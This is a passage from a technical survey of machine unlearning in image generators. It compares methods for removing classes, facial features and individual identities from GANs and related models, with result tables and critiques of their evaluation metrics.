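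Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran a controlled comparison on image classifiers. They removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, with three random seeds, using SalUn's mask, a random mask of equal size, or no mask. In every case the classifier stopped predicting the class. To test how well its internal features still identified the class, they averaged those features over five images of the forgotten class and checked whether other images of that class lay closest to this average.

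| Weights allowed to change | Forgotten class recovered |
|---|---|
| Saliency mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask, same size | 93.9% |
| All weights | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |

The mask made no meaningful difference. About 92% of the squared gradient was in the late layers before any masking, so all three versions changed much the same part of the network. The saliency masks were also barely specific to their class. Masks for two different classes had an intersection over union of 0.397, and a class's mask had one of 0.395 with a mask computed from the data to be kept. For two random masks of this size, it would be 0.333.

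These scores measure what remained of the forgotten class. They don't measure damage to the other classes, and limiting that damage is the main reason to restrict an edit in a generator. Gradients in a generator may also be spread differently over the layers.

No comparison of this kind seems to have been published for a GAN. The random-unit control in *GAN Dissection* tested switching units off, not training a chosen subset of weights. For eyeglasses in a StyleGAN2 face generator, the experiment could run as follows:

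1. Compute the gradient of a classifier's glasses score over a sample of generated faces, and select the 10% of weights where it is largest.
2. Make three other masks of the same size: random weights from the whole network, random weights with the same number in each layer as the located mask, and the weights located for another feature, such as bangs.
3. Train with each mask, and once with no mask, on the same positive samples with the same loss.
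4. Save the generator at regular intervals and compare FID at equal PUL, since a random mask might only remove the concept more slowly.

If editing the located weights removes glasses better than editing random weights from the whole network, but no better than editing random weights from the same layers, then finding the right layers is enough. If the mask for bangs removes glasses just as well, the gradient identifies weights that matter for faces in general. The located weights would have to work clearly better than all three masks to show that they have something to do with glasses in particular.

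Each version would need several runs. With three runs per mask, a difference of less than about five points would be hard to tell from chance if PUL varied between runs as much as it did for hats under the exponential repulsion loss.

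## Removing features and classes without locating them

An engineer can train a generator to stop producing a concept without first finding the weights responsible for it. This requires only a way to specify the unwanted content, such as a set of images, a classifier or a written prompt, and a loss that penalizes the generator for producing it. Locating the concept first is worth the extra work only if it removes more of the concept than this training does, or does less damage to the generator's other output.

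### Labelling unwanted images as fake

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, trained the discriminator to reject unwanted images along with generated ones, even if they came from the training set. The fakes are then a mixture:

p_fake = λ p_G + (1 − λ) p_Ω

Here p_G is the distribution of generated images and p_Ω that of the unwanted ones. Only the remaining training images count as real. Both networks start from their trained weights, and the discriminator raises, while the generator lowers,

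E_real[α₊ log D(x) + (1 − α₊) log(1 − D(x))] + E_fake[α₋ log D(x) + (1 − α₋) log(1 − D(x))]

With α₊ = 1 and α₋ = 0, this is the usual GAN objective. Kong and Chaudhuri used values such as 0.95 and 0.05, which keep the discriminator's scores from becoming too extreme. For handwritten digits they set λ to 0.85, so 15% of the fakes were unwanted digits.

They proved that the best generator under this loss reproduces the training data without the unwanted part. Plain adversarial training on the filtered data has the same optimum, but it may stall once the generator rarely draws a 4, whereas with this loss the discriminator keeps receiving 4s at a fixed rate. On CIFAR-10, lowering the share of unwanted images among the fakes from 20% to 5% raised the share of outputs that were still airplanes from 1.3% to 4.3%, but improved FID from 33.7 to 26.9.

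The engineer can specify the unwanted images with a fixed set of examples, a yes-or-no test, or a differentiable classifier. With a yes-or-no test, training runs in rounds, and each round adds newly generated images that fail the test to the fakes. A differentiable classifier can act on the discriminator directly, pulling its output towards α₋ for any image the classifier rejects. The three versions worked about equally well. In a small GAN trained on digits, they cut zeros from 11% of outputs to less than 0.01%. This took 8 passes through the training data, versus 200 for the original training.

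CIFAR-10 was harder, and redaction reduced cats only from 15.8% of outputs to between 2.5% and 3.5%. That was still lower than the 9.3% that the same classifier found when a generator was retrained from scratch without related images. Kong and Chaudhuri use a bell curve to explain why deleting data can fail. Suppose a model can only fit normal distributions, the data are standard normal, and we delete everything beyond ±1.5. The refitted curve is narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.74, but 4.3% of its mass still lies beyond ±1.5, compared with 13.4% before. Unlike deletion, redaction explicitly penalises the mass in that region.

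Results were weaker on faces. The target was any blurry face with black hair or any face with brown hair and eyeglasses, which together made up 83 of 50,000 generated images. After five passes, 19 to 34 remained, a PUL of 59 to 77%. The target was already rare, and five passes may have been too few.

Redaction can also target a flaw that never occurs in the training data, where there are no examples to delete before retraining. Kong and Chaudhuri used it against generated CIFAR-10 images that resemble several objects at once, and FID fell from 36.2 to 26.6. I suspect much of this gain came from the 30 extra passes of training, since FID also fell to between 26 and 28 when they removed airplanes with unwanted images making up only 5% of the fakes.

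The method's main drawback is that it needs the training set. Someone with only a downloaded generator could try generating images, sorting them, and using those instead, but the published tests don't cover this.

### Giving a latent code a new image

A generator that stops drawing a 7 must draw something else from the same latent code, and nearby codes should still give similar pictures. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning*, therefore chose the replacement explicitly:

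1. For each training image x₀ to be forgotten, search for the latent code z₀ from which the generator best reproduces it.
2. Choose a substitute image S(x₀). For a whole class, this is either the class's average image or the average image of the nearest other class.
3. Train the generator to produce the substitute from z₀, and the discriminator to give x₀ a low score.
4. Alternate this with ordinary GAN training that protects everything else.

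In step 3 the generator minimises

λ₁‖G(z₀) − S(x₀)‖² + λ₂‖V(G(z₀)) − V(S(x₀))‖² + log(1 − D(G(z₀)))

where V returns the features of an image classifier. The main experiments set λ₂ to zero, so only pixels counted. The discriminator minimises (D(x₀) − 0.1)² along with its usual loss on generated images.

This "cascaded" method needs the real images that are to be forgotten, and works better with some of the other training images. If those other images are missing, images from the original generator replace them in step 4, and another term keeps the discriminator's scores close to their original values.

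Sun and colleagues tested class removal on StyleGAN2 by removing handwritten 7s and CIFAR-10 horses. They trained until the FID between generated and real images of the class exceeded 150, starting from about 6 for the 7s and 12 for the horses. For the other digits, FID started near 3.5 and ended at 2.0 to 4.0 with other training images and 6.1 to 8.9 without them. For the other CIFAR-10 classes, it rose from 5.6 to between 9.7 and 13.8.

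An FID above 150 is poor evidence of removal, because a generator that draws distorted horses would also exceed that threshold. The class average is also an odd substitute, because even if training succeeds, the generator still draws one standard 7, which a classifier may well count as a 7.

The method can also target individual training images, but this worked poorly for faces. Forgetting 64 photographs raised FID from 12.4 to 21.8, and the discriminator still scored them much like other training photographs. The separation was 0.61, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

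### Making a latent shift permanent

Moon, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, used the latent code and needed no training images. They generated 500 images for digits and 5,000 for faces, and a person or a classifier sorted them by whether they showed the feature. They then subtracted the average latent code of the images without the feature from the average latent code of the images with it. This gives a direction n, here scaled to length one.

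The projection p(z) = nᵀz measures how far a code lies along this direction. The threshold t is the average projection of the sorted samples, and a code counts as containing the feature if p(z) is at least t. Moon and colleagues then train a copy of the generator, G_θ, against the frozen original, G:

- If z lacks the feature, minimise ‖G_θ(z) − G(z)‖₁, so that the picture stays the same.
- If z contains it, minimise ‖G_θ(z) − G(ẑ)‖₁, where ẑ = z − (p(z) − t)n.

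For example, if t is 0.5, a code with a projection of 1.7 moves back by 1.2, and the copy learns to generate the resulting image from the original code. A code with a projection of 0.3 keeps its original image. Training uses no discriminator, and because pixel losses tend to blur images, it adds a structural-similarity loss for codes with the feature.

This training alters only images that contain the feature, whereas a constant shift built into the generator's biases alters every image. Moon and colleagues locate the feature in the latent space, but not in the weights.

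On a StyleGAN trained on face photographs, it took about ten minutes on four graphics cards:

| Feature | Images with it, before | Images with it, after | PUL | FID, before | FID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 4.48% | 0.26% | 94.2% | 20.97 | 25.88 |
| Beard | 21.96% | 1.37% | 93.8% | 20.93 | 25.12 |
| Hat | 2.10% | 0.12% | 94.3% | 21.00 | 24.75 |
| Glasses | 6.16% | 0.19% | 96.9% | 20.86 | 23.86 |

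The FID values compare generated images with the full training set, including the faces with the removed feature, so some increase is inevitable. The same classifiers sorted the samples and scored the results, which may overstate how well the method works.

Moon and colleagues also asked 13 people to each sort 500 images by whether they showed glasses, which took about five minutes, and edited a generator for each person. Participants then compared pictures made from the same latent code before and after the edit. Only the glasses had changed in 45% of cases. One or two other features had changed in 43%, and more than two in 12%. Older people in these photographs wear glasses more often, so editing with the direction for glasses also made faces look younger.

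The edited generator can still produce the feature. In a Progressive GAN, Moon and colleagues adjusted 10,000 latent codes in small steps to bring back bangs, and used a second classifier to count the images that had them. The share of images with bangs rose from 0.96% to 5.54% in the edited generator, and from 3.54% to 14.28% in the original. Random sampling therefore understates how often a deliberate search can produce the feature.

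*Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) uses the same kind of search to improve removal in text-to-image diffusion models that produce a picture in one step. It searches for starting noise that exposes what removal has missed, then trains the model on that noise. Adding this procedure to five existing removal methods improved forgetting by an average of 32.66% relative to each method alone, and left the quality of unrelated content about the same. A GAN's latent code plays the same role as starting noise, so training on the codes that bring bangs back might remove bangs more thoroughly.

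### Replacing the samples with a prompt

Sorting images by whether they show glasses is quick, but a rare concept may appear in only a handful of samples. Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2025) introduced Text-to-Unlearn, which needs only a text prompt, in *Prompting Forgetting*. They describe it as the first framework to guide unlearning in GANs with another medium, here language. As with text-to-image models, an engineer can type "eyeglasses" instead of collecting examples. A prompt is less useful for flaws that have no common name, such as the defects Bau and colleagues found by looking at pictures.

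*Targeted GAN Unlearning via Mode Suppression under Memory Budgets*, from the NeurIPS 2025 programme, addresses the resources needed to train and store the edit. It restricts the edit to low-rank weight changes without first identifying where the concept is located. It lists mode collapse as one of the particular risks of unlearning in GANs.

### Other generators that work in one step

In March 2026, Choi and colleagues introduced the class-removal method that outperformed SalUn on one-step generators. These generators aren't GANs, but they are trained in a similar way, using a second network that scores images and pulls the generator towards a target distribution.

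The method starts from 512 real images of the unwanted class and averages their features in a pre-trained network. Let d be the cosine distance between this average and the features of a newly generated image. The cost of the image is

- λ(m − d) if d is less than a margin m, which pushes the image away from the class;
- τ‖G_new(z) − G_old(z)‖² otherwise, which keeps the image close to its original version.

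The target distribution is the original generator's own output, so the method needs no real images of the other classes. That output includes the unwanted class, so matching it exactly would bring the class back. Choi and colleagues therefore used unbalanced optimal transport, which penalizes departures from the target instead of forbidding them. The generator drops the class when the penalty for generating it exceeds the penalty for departing from the target.

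On the second of their two CIFAR-10 generators, called MeanFlow, the method again had the best averages over the three classes:

| Method | Average PUL | Average FID |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 8.01 |
| SalUn | 75.83% | 32.72 |
| Selective Amnesia | 80.51% | 41.51 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.92% | 70.69 |
| Unbalanced transport | 92.44% | 19.53 |

Selective Amnesia is based on elastic weight consolidation. In one case not visible in the averages, SalUn removed more than the transport method, eliminating 99.35% of cars against 90.63%, but its FID was 62.77 against 17.69 (lower is better). Choi and colleagues had to adapt all the older methods from many-step diffusion models, which may have weakened them.

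On larger photographs, the transport method removed 85.08% of goldfish and raised FID from 11.57 to 20.16. The margin m needs careful tuning. In a test on ships, m = 0.34 worked best. At 0.30 or less, traces of ships remained, and at 0.40 or more, the edit began to damage neighbouring classes.

### Three methods on one small GAN

Tiwary and colleagues compared cascaded unlearning, redaction and Adapt-then-Unlearn on a DC-GAN, an early convolutional GAN for small images, trained on handwritten digits. They ran all three methods themselves. These are the results for removing the digit 4, with the variation between runs:

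| Method | PUL | FID | Ret-FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded unlearning | 95.49 ± 0.37% | 11.61 ± 1.81 | 11.57 ± 0.79 |
| Redaction | 97.70 ± 0.26% | 12.82 ± 1.11 | 8.93 ± 0.86 |
| Adapt-then-Unlearn | 99.18 ± 0.28% | 9.72 ± 1.33 | 7.23 ± 1.28 |

The differences in PUL are larger than the variation between runs, but the difference in FID is less clear, since 9.72 and 11.61 are about one standard deviation apart. Results for the other digits were closer. For the digit 1, Adapt-then-Unlearn led redaction by only 98.76% to 98.13%. For the digit 8, their FIDs were practically equal, at 10.27 and 10.32.

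Kong and Chaudhuri had got a better result for the digit 4 with their own DC-GAN. The yes-or-no version of redaction, the one used in the comparison, reduced 4s from 9.9% of outputs to 0.092%, a PUL of 99.1%, which nearly closes the gap. For the digit 1, their run left no 1s in 50,000 images. They used a different classifier and trained their own generator, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the rerun may understate how well redaction can work. Cascaded unlearning was also tested outside its original setting, since Sun and colleagues had developed and tested it on StyleGAN2.

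The two older methods are designed to use real training images, while Adapt-then-Unlearn can work with 1,000 generated ones, so access to data should have favoured the older methods. If each method received the data it was designed for, Adapt-then-Unlearn matched redaction with much less data, which is more impressive than the extra point or two of PUL.

### The standard for a located edit

The DC-GAN comparison can't show whether locating a concept helps remove it, because none of the three methods picks out units, layers or input patterns. Adapt-then-Unlearn comes closest because it uses a direction in parameter space, but that direction covers every weight, and most of the removal of hats and bangs came from the positive samples. Digits are also the easiest case. All three methods removed more than 95% of every digit tested, so a method that located the digit first could do only slightly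 better.

Facial features are a more demanding test. The best benchmark for them is probably the method of Moon and colleagues, which removed 94 to 97% of four features without any training images. No edit that first locates the feature has a comparable score. Bau and colleagues didn't count how often their eyeglasses edit succeeded, but their rank-one edit for watermarks left none in 1,000 pictures. Nobody seems to have tried redaction or latent-guided training on those watermarks.

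Locating may be more useful for limiting collateral loss. When Bau and colleagues turned domes into spires, the rest of the picture barely changed (LPIPS 0.02), whereas Moon and colleagues' participants saw unintended changes in more than half of the faces. But a dome is easier to separate from its surroundings than glasses are from age. A fair test would use both methods to remove glasses from the same StyleGAN2, with the same sorted samples, and compare the changes outside the eye region at equal PUL.

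## Removing one person's face

Removing a person's face at their request requires a much narrower edit than removing glasses or beards. The generator has to stop producing that face but keep producing all the others, including very similar ones.

No unit or style channel is specific to one person. The units that shape a nose do so in every face, and a face is recognisable because of how it combines common features. A segmentation network can label a nose but can't identify the person. A random sample of images doesn't help either, because it would almost never include that person.

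Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, point out that a face generator can reproduce people who were not in its training data. This requires an inversion network, a second network that turns a photograph into a latent code from which the generator can redraw it. The code determines who is in the picture, and the generator's weights supply a general ability to draw faces. The weights may therefore contain no record of the person to find, and retraining without their photographs would probably leave the face just as easy to reproduce.

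Identities have a rough location in the latent space. Seo and colleagues plotted the codes for five photographs of each of several celebrities, and codes for the same person lay close together. A small region of codes can therefore specify a person, although other people's codes may lie nearby.

### The task on EG3D

Seo and colleagues worked with EG3D, a face generator that can show the same head from different angles. It draws a picture in two steps:

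x = R(G(w); c)

G is a StyleGAN2 backbone that turns the code w into features on three planes, and R renders those features from camera position c. The inversion network E converts a photograph x_u of the person into the code w_u = E(x_u). Only the weights of G may change.

The edit starts from a single photograph. Afterwards, neither its code, w_u, nor the codes for other photographs of the same person should produce that person's face. A face-recognition network checks this by comparing the pictures generated from the same code before and after the edit. I'll call the resulting score the identity similarity. It is 1 before any edit, when the two pictures are identical, and close to 0 for unrelated faces.

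### A target beyond the average face

The generator has to produce a different person's face from w_u, so the first step is to choose a substitute. Sun and colleagues had already used substitute images to remove whole classes. Seo and colleagues' baseline uses the average face, generated from the average code w̄. This works badly for people who look average, because the substitute still resembles them.

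Their full method, GUIDE, therefore goes past the average and out the other side:

w_t = w̄ − d · (w_u − w̄) / ‖w_u − w̄‖

with d = 30. If a person's code lies 5 units from the average, the baseline moves it by 5 units and GUIDE by 35. Later papers sometimes describe GUIDE as replacing everyone with the average face, but its targets differ from person to person. With d at 50 or more, the target faces themselves become distorted.

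Training then combines three losses:

- The new generator's output for w_u should match the original generator's output for w_t, in features, in appearance and in the face-recognition network's judgement.
- The same should hold for nearby codes, so that w_u + Δ gives the face that w_t + Δ used to give. Each Δ has a random direction and a length of up to 15.
- For randomly drawn codes, the picture should stay the same, as measured by LPIPS.

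The second loss is meant to extend the removal to the person's other photographs, and the third to preserve other people's faces. Training updates the whole backbone and takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

Seo and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested them on celebrities from CelebA-HQ, a different dataset from the one used to train EG3D. The last column is the FID between the original generator's images and the edited one's:

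| Version | Similarity, given photo | Similarity, other photos | FID from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average face as target | 0.12 | 0.28 | 9.52 |
| Target beyond the average | 0.02 | 0.15 | 13.02 |
| With nearby codes | 0.01 | 0.14 | 13.63 |
| With random codes protected (GUIDE) | 0.03 | 0.17 | 7.88 |

Most of the removal comes from the more distant target. With that target, the gain from nearby codes is 0.01, far less than the variation between people (about 0.08), though Seo and colleagues call it remarkable. The gain was larger when the target was the average face, where nearby codes lowered the similarity of other photographs from 0.28 to 0.21.

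People from the training set were not obviously harder to remove. Their similarity fell to 0.06, against 0.03 for the celebrities and 0.14 for faces drawn from random codes. The difference might be bigger if the weights held a special record of the training faces. GUIDE also worked on an ordinary StyleGAN2, with a similarity of 0.01 for celebrities and an FID of 6.07.

### What happens to other people

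*SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used real photographs to measure identity similarity for people the generator was supposed to keep. In ten runs that each removed one person with GUIDE, the average similarity for the retained people was only 0.50, a problem that the FID scores had not shown.

GUIDE protects randomly drawn codes and also uses such codes in its FID test. Codes for real photographs come from the inversion network and may lie in parts of the latent space that this protection rarely reaches. Nguyen and colleagues also found that images of the people closest to a forgotten person in the latent space degraded most, while random faces changed little.

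Their own method, SUGAR, learns a separate substitute for each person. A small network T takes the person's offset from the average, w_u − w̄, and returns a new offset, which replaces the old one in GUIDE's formula for w_t. They train T to keep the backbone's features close to the originals while making the rendered face look like someone else. The substitute can therefore share the person's general appearance, and the generator has less to change.

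SUGAR also adds an explicit constraint to protect other people's faces. It samples codes at a fixed distance around each forgotten one, estimates which weights matter for drawing those faces, and uses elastic weight consolidation to penalize changes to those weights. The printed formula for importance can't be quite right, because it uses the gradient of a loss that compares the new generator with the original, taken at the original weights. The two generators are identical there, so the loss is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and every weight gets an importance of zero. The code presumably computes something else.

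These are the similarities when several people from the training set are removed at once:

| People removed | GUIDE, forgotten | GUIDE, retained | SUGAR, forgotten | SUGAR, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 50 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

After 50 removals, GUIDE has in effect removed everybody. SUGAR preserves retained people much better but also leaves forgotten people looking more like themselves. The gap in similarity between the two groups is only 0.12, so the edit is no longer very selective. In a separate test with 200 people, the similarities were 0.28 for forgotten people and 0.41 for retained people, and Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some retained faces had begun to change.

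They argue that similarity needn't be close to zero as long as nobody recognises the person. To test this, they showed volunteers an original face and five candidates, one produced by an edited generator from that face's code and four showing real people who looked similar. Volunteers could also answer "none of the above". For people the generator was meant to retain, volunteers chose SUGAR's picture 86% of the time and GUIDE's only 1.9% of the time. For people it was meant to forget, most volunteers found no match with either method. This is good evidence that a similarity of around 0.3 can be low enough to stop people recognising a face, though face-recognition software might still detect the remaining resemblance.

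The choice of substitute face seems to matter far more than the constraint on the weights. Without elastic weight consolidation, the similarity of retained people fell only from 0.590 to 0.581. When Nguyen and colleagues went back to using the average face as the target, it fell to 0.324, and the similarity of forgotten people fell from 0.351 to 0.050. The damage an edit does therefore depends heavily on how far it has to move the face. SUGAR, like GUIDE, updates the entire backbone.

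The substitute face also affects privacy. In Nguyen and colleagues' plots, the features GUIDE produced for forgotten people formed a separate cluster, so an outsider could tell that someone had been removed. SUGAR's substitutes were mixed in with ordinary faces.

### Freezing the original weights

*LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves all the original weights unchanged and trains only adapters, which are small modules inserted after each resolution stage of the backbone. The adapters have 1.51 million weights, about 5% of the backbone's 28.20 million.

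Each adapter moves the features h in several small steps:

h ← h + Δt · f(h, t)

where f is a network of two 1 × 1 convolutions, Δt is 0.4 and there are four steps. This approximates a differential equation, in which the features flow along a path from the old face to the new one. That is what "continuous" means in LEGATO. It has nothing to do with handling one request after another.

Chen and colleagues use GUIDE's target and main losses. To limit damage, they add a penalty on changes in f between consecutive steps, which keeps the path smooth. They also set the last layer of each adapter to zero at the start, so that the adapter initially changes nothing.

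They compared LEGATO with GUIDE and with methods they adapted from other kinds of unlearning, again on celebrities:

| Method | Similarity, given photo | Similarity, other photos | FID from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.02 | 0.23 | 7.44 |
| SalUn | −0.01 | 0.19 | 7.55 |
| Ordinary adapters, same size | −0.01 | 0.16 | 7.08 |
| LEGATO | 0.00 | 0.18 | 6.09 |

LEGATO does the least damage by this measure, although an FID on random codes could again miss damage to images of real people. It isn't clear how much the continuous path contributes, because taking the whole path in a single step of 1.6 was nearly as good, with an FID of 6.73 and slightly lower similarity for other photographs (0.16).

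The step size Δt affected image quality more than forgetting, although Chen and colleagues also present it as a way to control how strongly the generator forgets. With four steps, increasing Δt from 0.1 to 1.0 changed the similarity of the given photograph by no more than 0.01, and that of other photographs only from 0.18 to 0.15.

They removed at most three people. After the third removal, similarity was −0.02 for the given photographs and 0.20 for other photographs, and FID had risen only to 6.34. In the same test, GUIDE's similarities rose to 0.28 and 0.47.

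The paper proves a theorem that LEGATO can remove several people without conflict, using the standard fact that paths of a differential equation from different starting points never meet. But the proof assumes the two things an engineer would want to know, that each person occupies a separate region and that the edit changes nothing outside the forgotten regions. An adapter applies the same f to every face, so nothing in its design confines the edit to one region, and the nonzero FID on random codes suggests that the edit does spread.

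Freezing the weights also leaves the original generator intact, so the adapters, like an output filter, hide the person's face only while they are attached.

### One request after another

Removal requests rarely arrive all at once, and training to remove a new person can undo an earlier removal. Nguyen and colleagues tested four rounds of removals, with two people in each. Under GUIDE, the similarity of retained people fell from 0.33 after the first round to 0.22 after the fourth. Under SUGAR, it rose from 0.57 to 0.62, though FID for the retained faces worsened from 68 to 100.

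Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *ROVER*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, designed a method specifically for successive requests. Like GUIDE, it trains the whole generator. It adds a loss intended to keep each new weight change from interfering with earlier ones. If θ is the weight vector before the request and Δθ the change, the loss is

‖Δθ − (θᵀΔθ / ‖θ‖²) θ‖²

This is the squared length of the part of Δθ that is perpendicular to θ. Huang and colleagues say they want successive changes to be perpendicular to one another, but minimising this loss instead favours changes parallel to θ, which only rescale the weights. With millions of weights, almost any useful change is nearly perpendicular to θ, so in practice the loss penalises large changes of any kind. That could still protect earlier removals by keeping the generator's weights close to their values after the previous request.

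The results are better than GUIDE's, but ROVER also gets worse as requests accumulate:

| Requests handled | GUIDE, similarity | ROVER, similarity | GUIDE, FID from original | ROVER, FID from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 8.26 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 9.45 | 8.02 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 9.81 | 9.68 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 11.22 | 10.73 |

After five removal requests, ROVER performs about as well as GUIDE did after two. Nobody has published results for hundreds of successive requests, which a public face generator might well receive.

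### Whether the face comes back

Huang and colleagues also tested whether further training could restore a removed person. Under GUIDE, the similarity returned to about 0.9 in all three settings, so the training almost completely undid the removal. Under ROVER, the similarity stayed between 0.04 and 0.10.

ROVER screens incoming training requests and keeps suspicious ones away from the real generator, whose weights then stay fixed. The low similarity shows that the screening worked, which is useful for an operator who controls all training. It doesn't measure what the weights still contain, so it doesn't mean that ROVER erased the face more thoroughly.

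GUIDE's rebound is more informative. It fits the earlier findings that fine-tuned generators and unlearned classifiers can regain abilities they seemed to have lost, and it suggests that GUIDE suppressed the generator's ability to draw the person without destroying it.

However, a removed face might return quickly because a generator that can draw people who weren't in its training data may be able to learn any face quickly. To distinguish these explanations, one could compare how quickly the removed face returns with how quickly the generator learns a face it has never been able to draw. If the removed face returned much faster, the weights probably still held something specific to that person.

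### No weights for one person

All four methods locate the person in the latent space, as a code and nearby codes, and train the generator to generate different faces from them. None identifies weights specific to that person. GUIDE, SUGAR and ROVER update the whole backbone, and LEGATO adds new weights that act on every face.

The LEGATO comparison comes closest to testing whether locating the weights helps, because it includes SalUn, which selects weights by their gradient. SalUn was slightly better than GUIDE at removing the face and no better at preserving other faces, but the comparison didn't include a random mask as a control.

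Outside GANs, one method does locate what to change before changing it. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, worked on diffusion models that draw portraits from a photograph and a prompt. An image encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and they retrained only this encoder. To find the numbers related to identity, they swapped another person's face into the photograph and noted which numbers changed most. They then shifted only those numbers for the person to be forgotten.

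With one person removed, the similarity between other people's photographs and their generated portraits was 0.55 with locating, compared with 0.14 for a version that shifted everything. With five people removed, the figures were 0.53 and 0.01. Locating may explain the difference, but the version that shifted everything also lacked a definite target and pushed the person's features as far away as possible. The SUGAR results show how much the target alone can matter.

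The located numbers seem to describe identity in general rather than one specific person. Across 1,000 face swaps, some numbers were among those that changed most much more often than others.

After a region is redirected, the edited generator can still draw a huge variety of faces, and a code outside that region might also give a close likeness of the removed person. All four GAN methods keep the inversion network fixed, so their main tests check only the codes where the original generator would have drawn that person. A deliberate search for the removed person, like the one Moon and colleagues ran for bangs, would be a harder test than any of the similarity scores above.

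## How removal and collateral loss are measured

The similarity score for a removed face depends on which latent codes the researchers test. The result for a removed feature such as glasses also depends on the classifier that counts them. To measure collateral loss, researchers must decide what the generator should produce once the concept is gone.

### One classifier for sorting and scoring

*Adapt then Unlearn* uses the same classifier to sort the samples and to count the negative images for PUL. For faces, Tiwary and colleagues used a network trained on CelebA, the larger collection of celebrity photographs from which CelebA-HQ comes. Its test accuracy is 91.93%, compared with 99.07% for the digit classifier.

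The classifier therefore repeats its sorting mistakes when it scores the edit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 faces wear glasses, ten of them rimless, and the classifier never recognises rimless glasses. Those ten faces go into the positive samples, so training preserves them. If the edit removes all the other glasses, PUL is 100%, although a fifth of the glasses remain. False detections, such as dark eye sockets taken for glasses, also raise PUL, because training makes those faces rarer.

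A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two networks trained on the same labels may well make the same ones. Even people disagree about some features. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA photographs. The two labelers disagreed about glasses in three photographs and about bangs in 150. In another sample from CelebA, only about 16% of faces had the label "bangs", so a difference of a few points in PUL for bangs means little.

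### Retraining as a yardstick

For six of the ten concepts, the edit with the exponential repulsion loss had a higher PUL than a generator retrained without the concept:

| Concept removed | PUL, retrained | PUL, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 84.47% | 90.45% |
| Hats | 98.65% | 94.40% |
| Baldness | 72.13% | 93.97% |
| Eyeglasses | 58.57% | 93.63% |
| Cats | 93.37% | 95.76% |
| Dogs | 85.96% | 79.21% |
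| Wild animals | 88.60% | 89.09% |
| Digit 1 | 98.80% | 99.32% |
| Digit 4 | 98.58% | 96.23% |
| Digit 8 | 99.72% | 95.22% |

If a third of the original images show dogs and the classifier mistakes 5.2% of cats and wild animals for dogs, a generator that produces no dogs has a PUL of 86%. Such mistakes are plausible because the wild animals include wolves and foxes. The edited generator's PUL is below 86%, so it probably still produces some dogs.

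For eyeglasses, retraining scores 35 points below the edit. Labelling errors could contribute to this gap, because they may have left a few faces with glasses in the training data. Wu and colleagues found glasses in 0.43% of the CelebA photographs labelled as having none. If 5% of faces originally wore glasses, errors at that rate would leave about 9% of the faces with glasses in the data. Retraining would then have a PUL of 91%, far above its actual score of 59%.

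Label errors look like a better explanation for baldness. Of the photographs labeled "not bald", 0.41% show bald people, and these remain in the training data after the photographs labeled "bald" are deleted. In a sample where 3% of faces are labeled "bald", these errors would limit retraining to a score of about 80%, not far from the measured 72%. Although 43.4% of the "bald" labels were also wrong, those errors only cause people who aren't bald to be deleted, which leaves no baldness behind. The same calculation gives a limit of about 70% for hats, however, and retraining scored 98.65%.

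The calculation probably fails for hats because the classifier was trained on the same labels. The two annotators mostly disagreed about scarves, visors and other head coverings. If scarves aren't labeled as hats in CelebA, a classifier trained on those labels won't recognize them as hats either, and the scarves that remain don't lower PUL. Only random label errors would lower PUL much, and CelebA's baldness labels seem fairly consistent. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs, both copies were labeled "bald" in about 140 pairs, and only one copy was in 25.

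Classifier errors could explain the whole gap for eyeglasses, but only if the edit also removed more than glasses. Suppose 750 of 15,000 faces wear glasses, and the classifier finds all of them but also flags 3.42% of faces without glasses. It then counts about 1,237 faces before the edit and 513 in a generator that draws no glasses, which gives a PUL of 58.5%. To reach 93.63%, the edited generator must produce only 79 flagged faces. It would therefore have to lose the real glasses and most of the faces that the classifier mistakes for faces with glasses. Using the same classifier for sorting and scoring encourages this additional loss.

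However, the explanation requires 39% of the faces flagged before the edit to be false alarms, which is a lot for something as visible as glasses. *SAGE* (2026) describes a manual check of 3,437 face photographs that a commercial service had labelled as showing eyewear, of which only 39 (1.1%) showed none. The service had mislabelled some hat-brim shadows and face paint as sunglasses. Classifiers may do worse on generated faces, but the gap between 1.1% and 39% is large enough to leave the cause uncertain. Looking at a few hundred flagged images from the retrained generator would probably settle the question.

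### Two correct answers for bangs

Suppose a generator's output is 1,000 faces, of which 500 are women. Bangs appear on 200 faces, 160 of them women's. There are two reasonable ways to have no bangs:

| Target | Faces | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Drop every face with bangs | 800 | 340 | 42.5% |
| Keep every face and change the hair | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

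A fall from 50% to 42.5% is exactly right if the aim is to stop generating faces with bangs, but it is collateral loss if the aim is to keep those faces and remove only the bangs.

Tiwary and colleagues' training objective corresponds to dropping the unwanted images from the data, because the adversarial loss is lowest when the generator reproduces the positive samples. Their FID and Ret-FID also compare the result with data that excludes those images. But when they checked other features, they treated any change as harm. They generated 15,000 images before and after removing bangs, counted several other features with the classifiers, and reported the percentage change in each count, with lower values counting as better.

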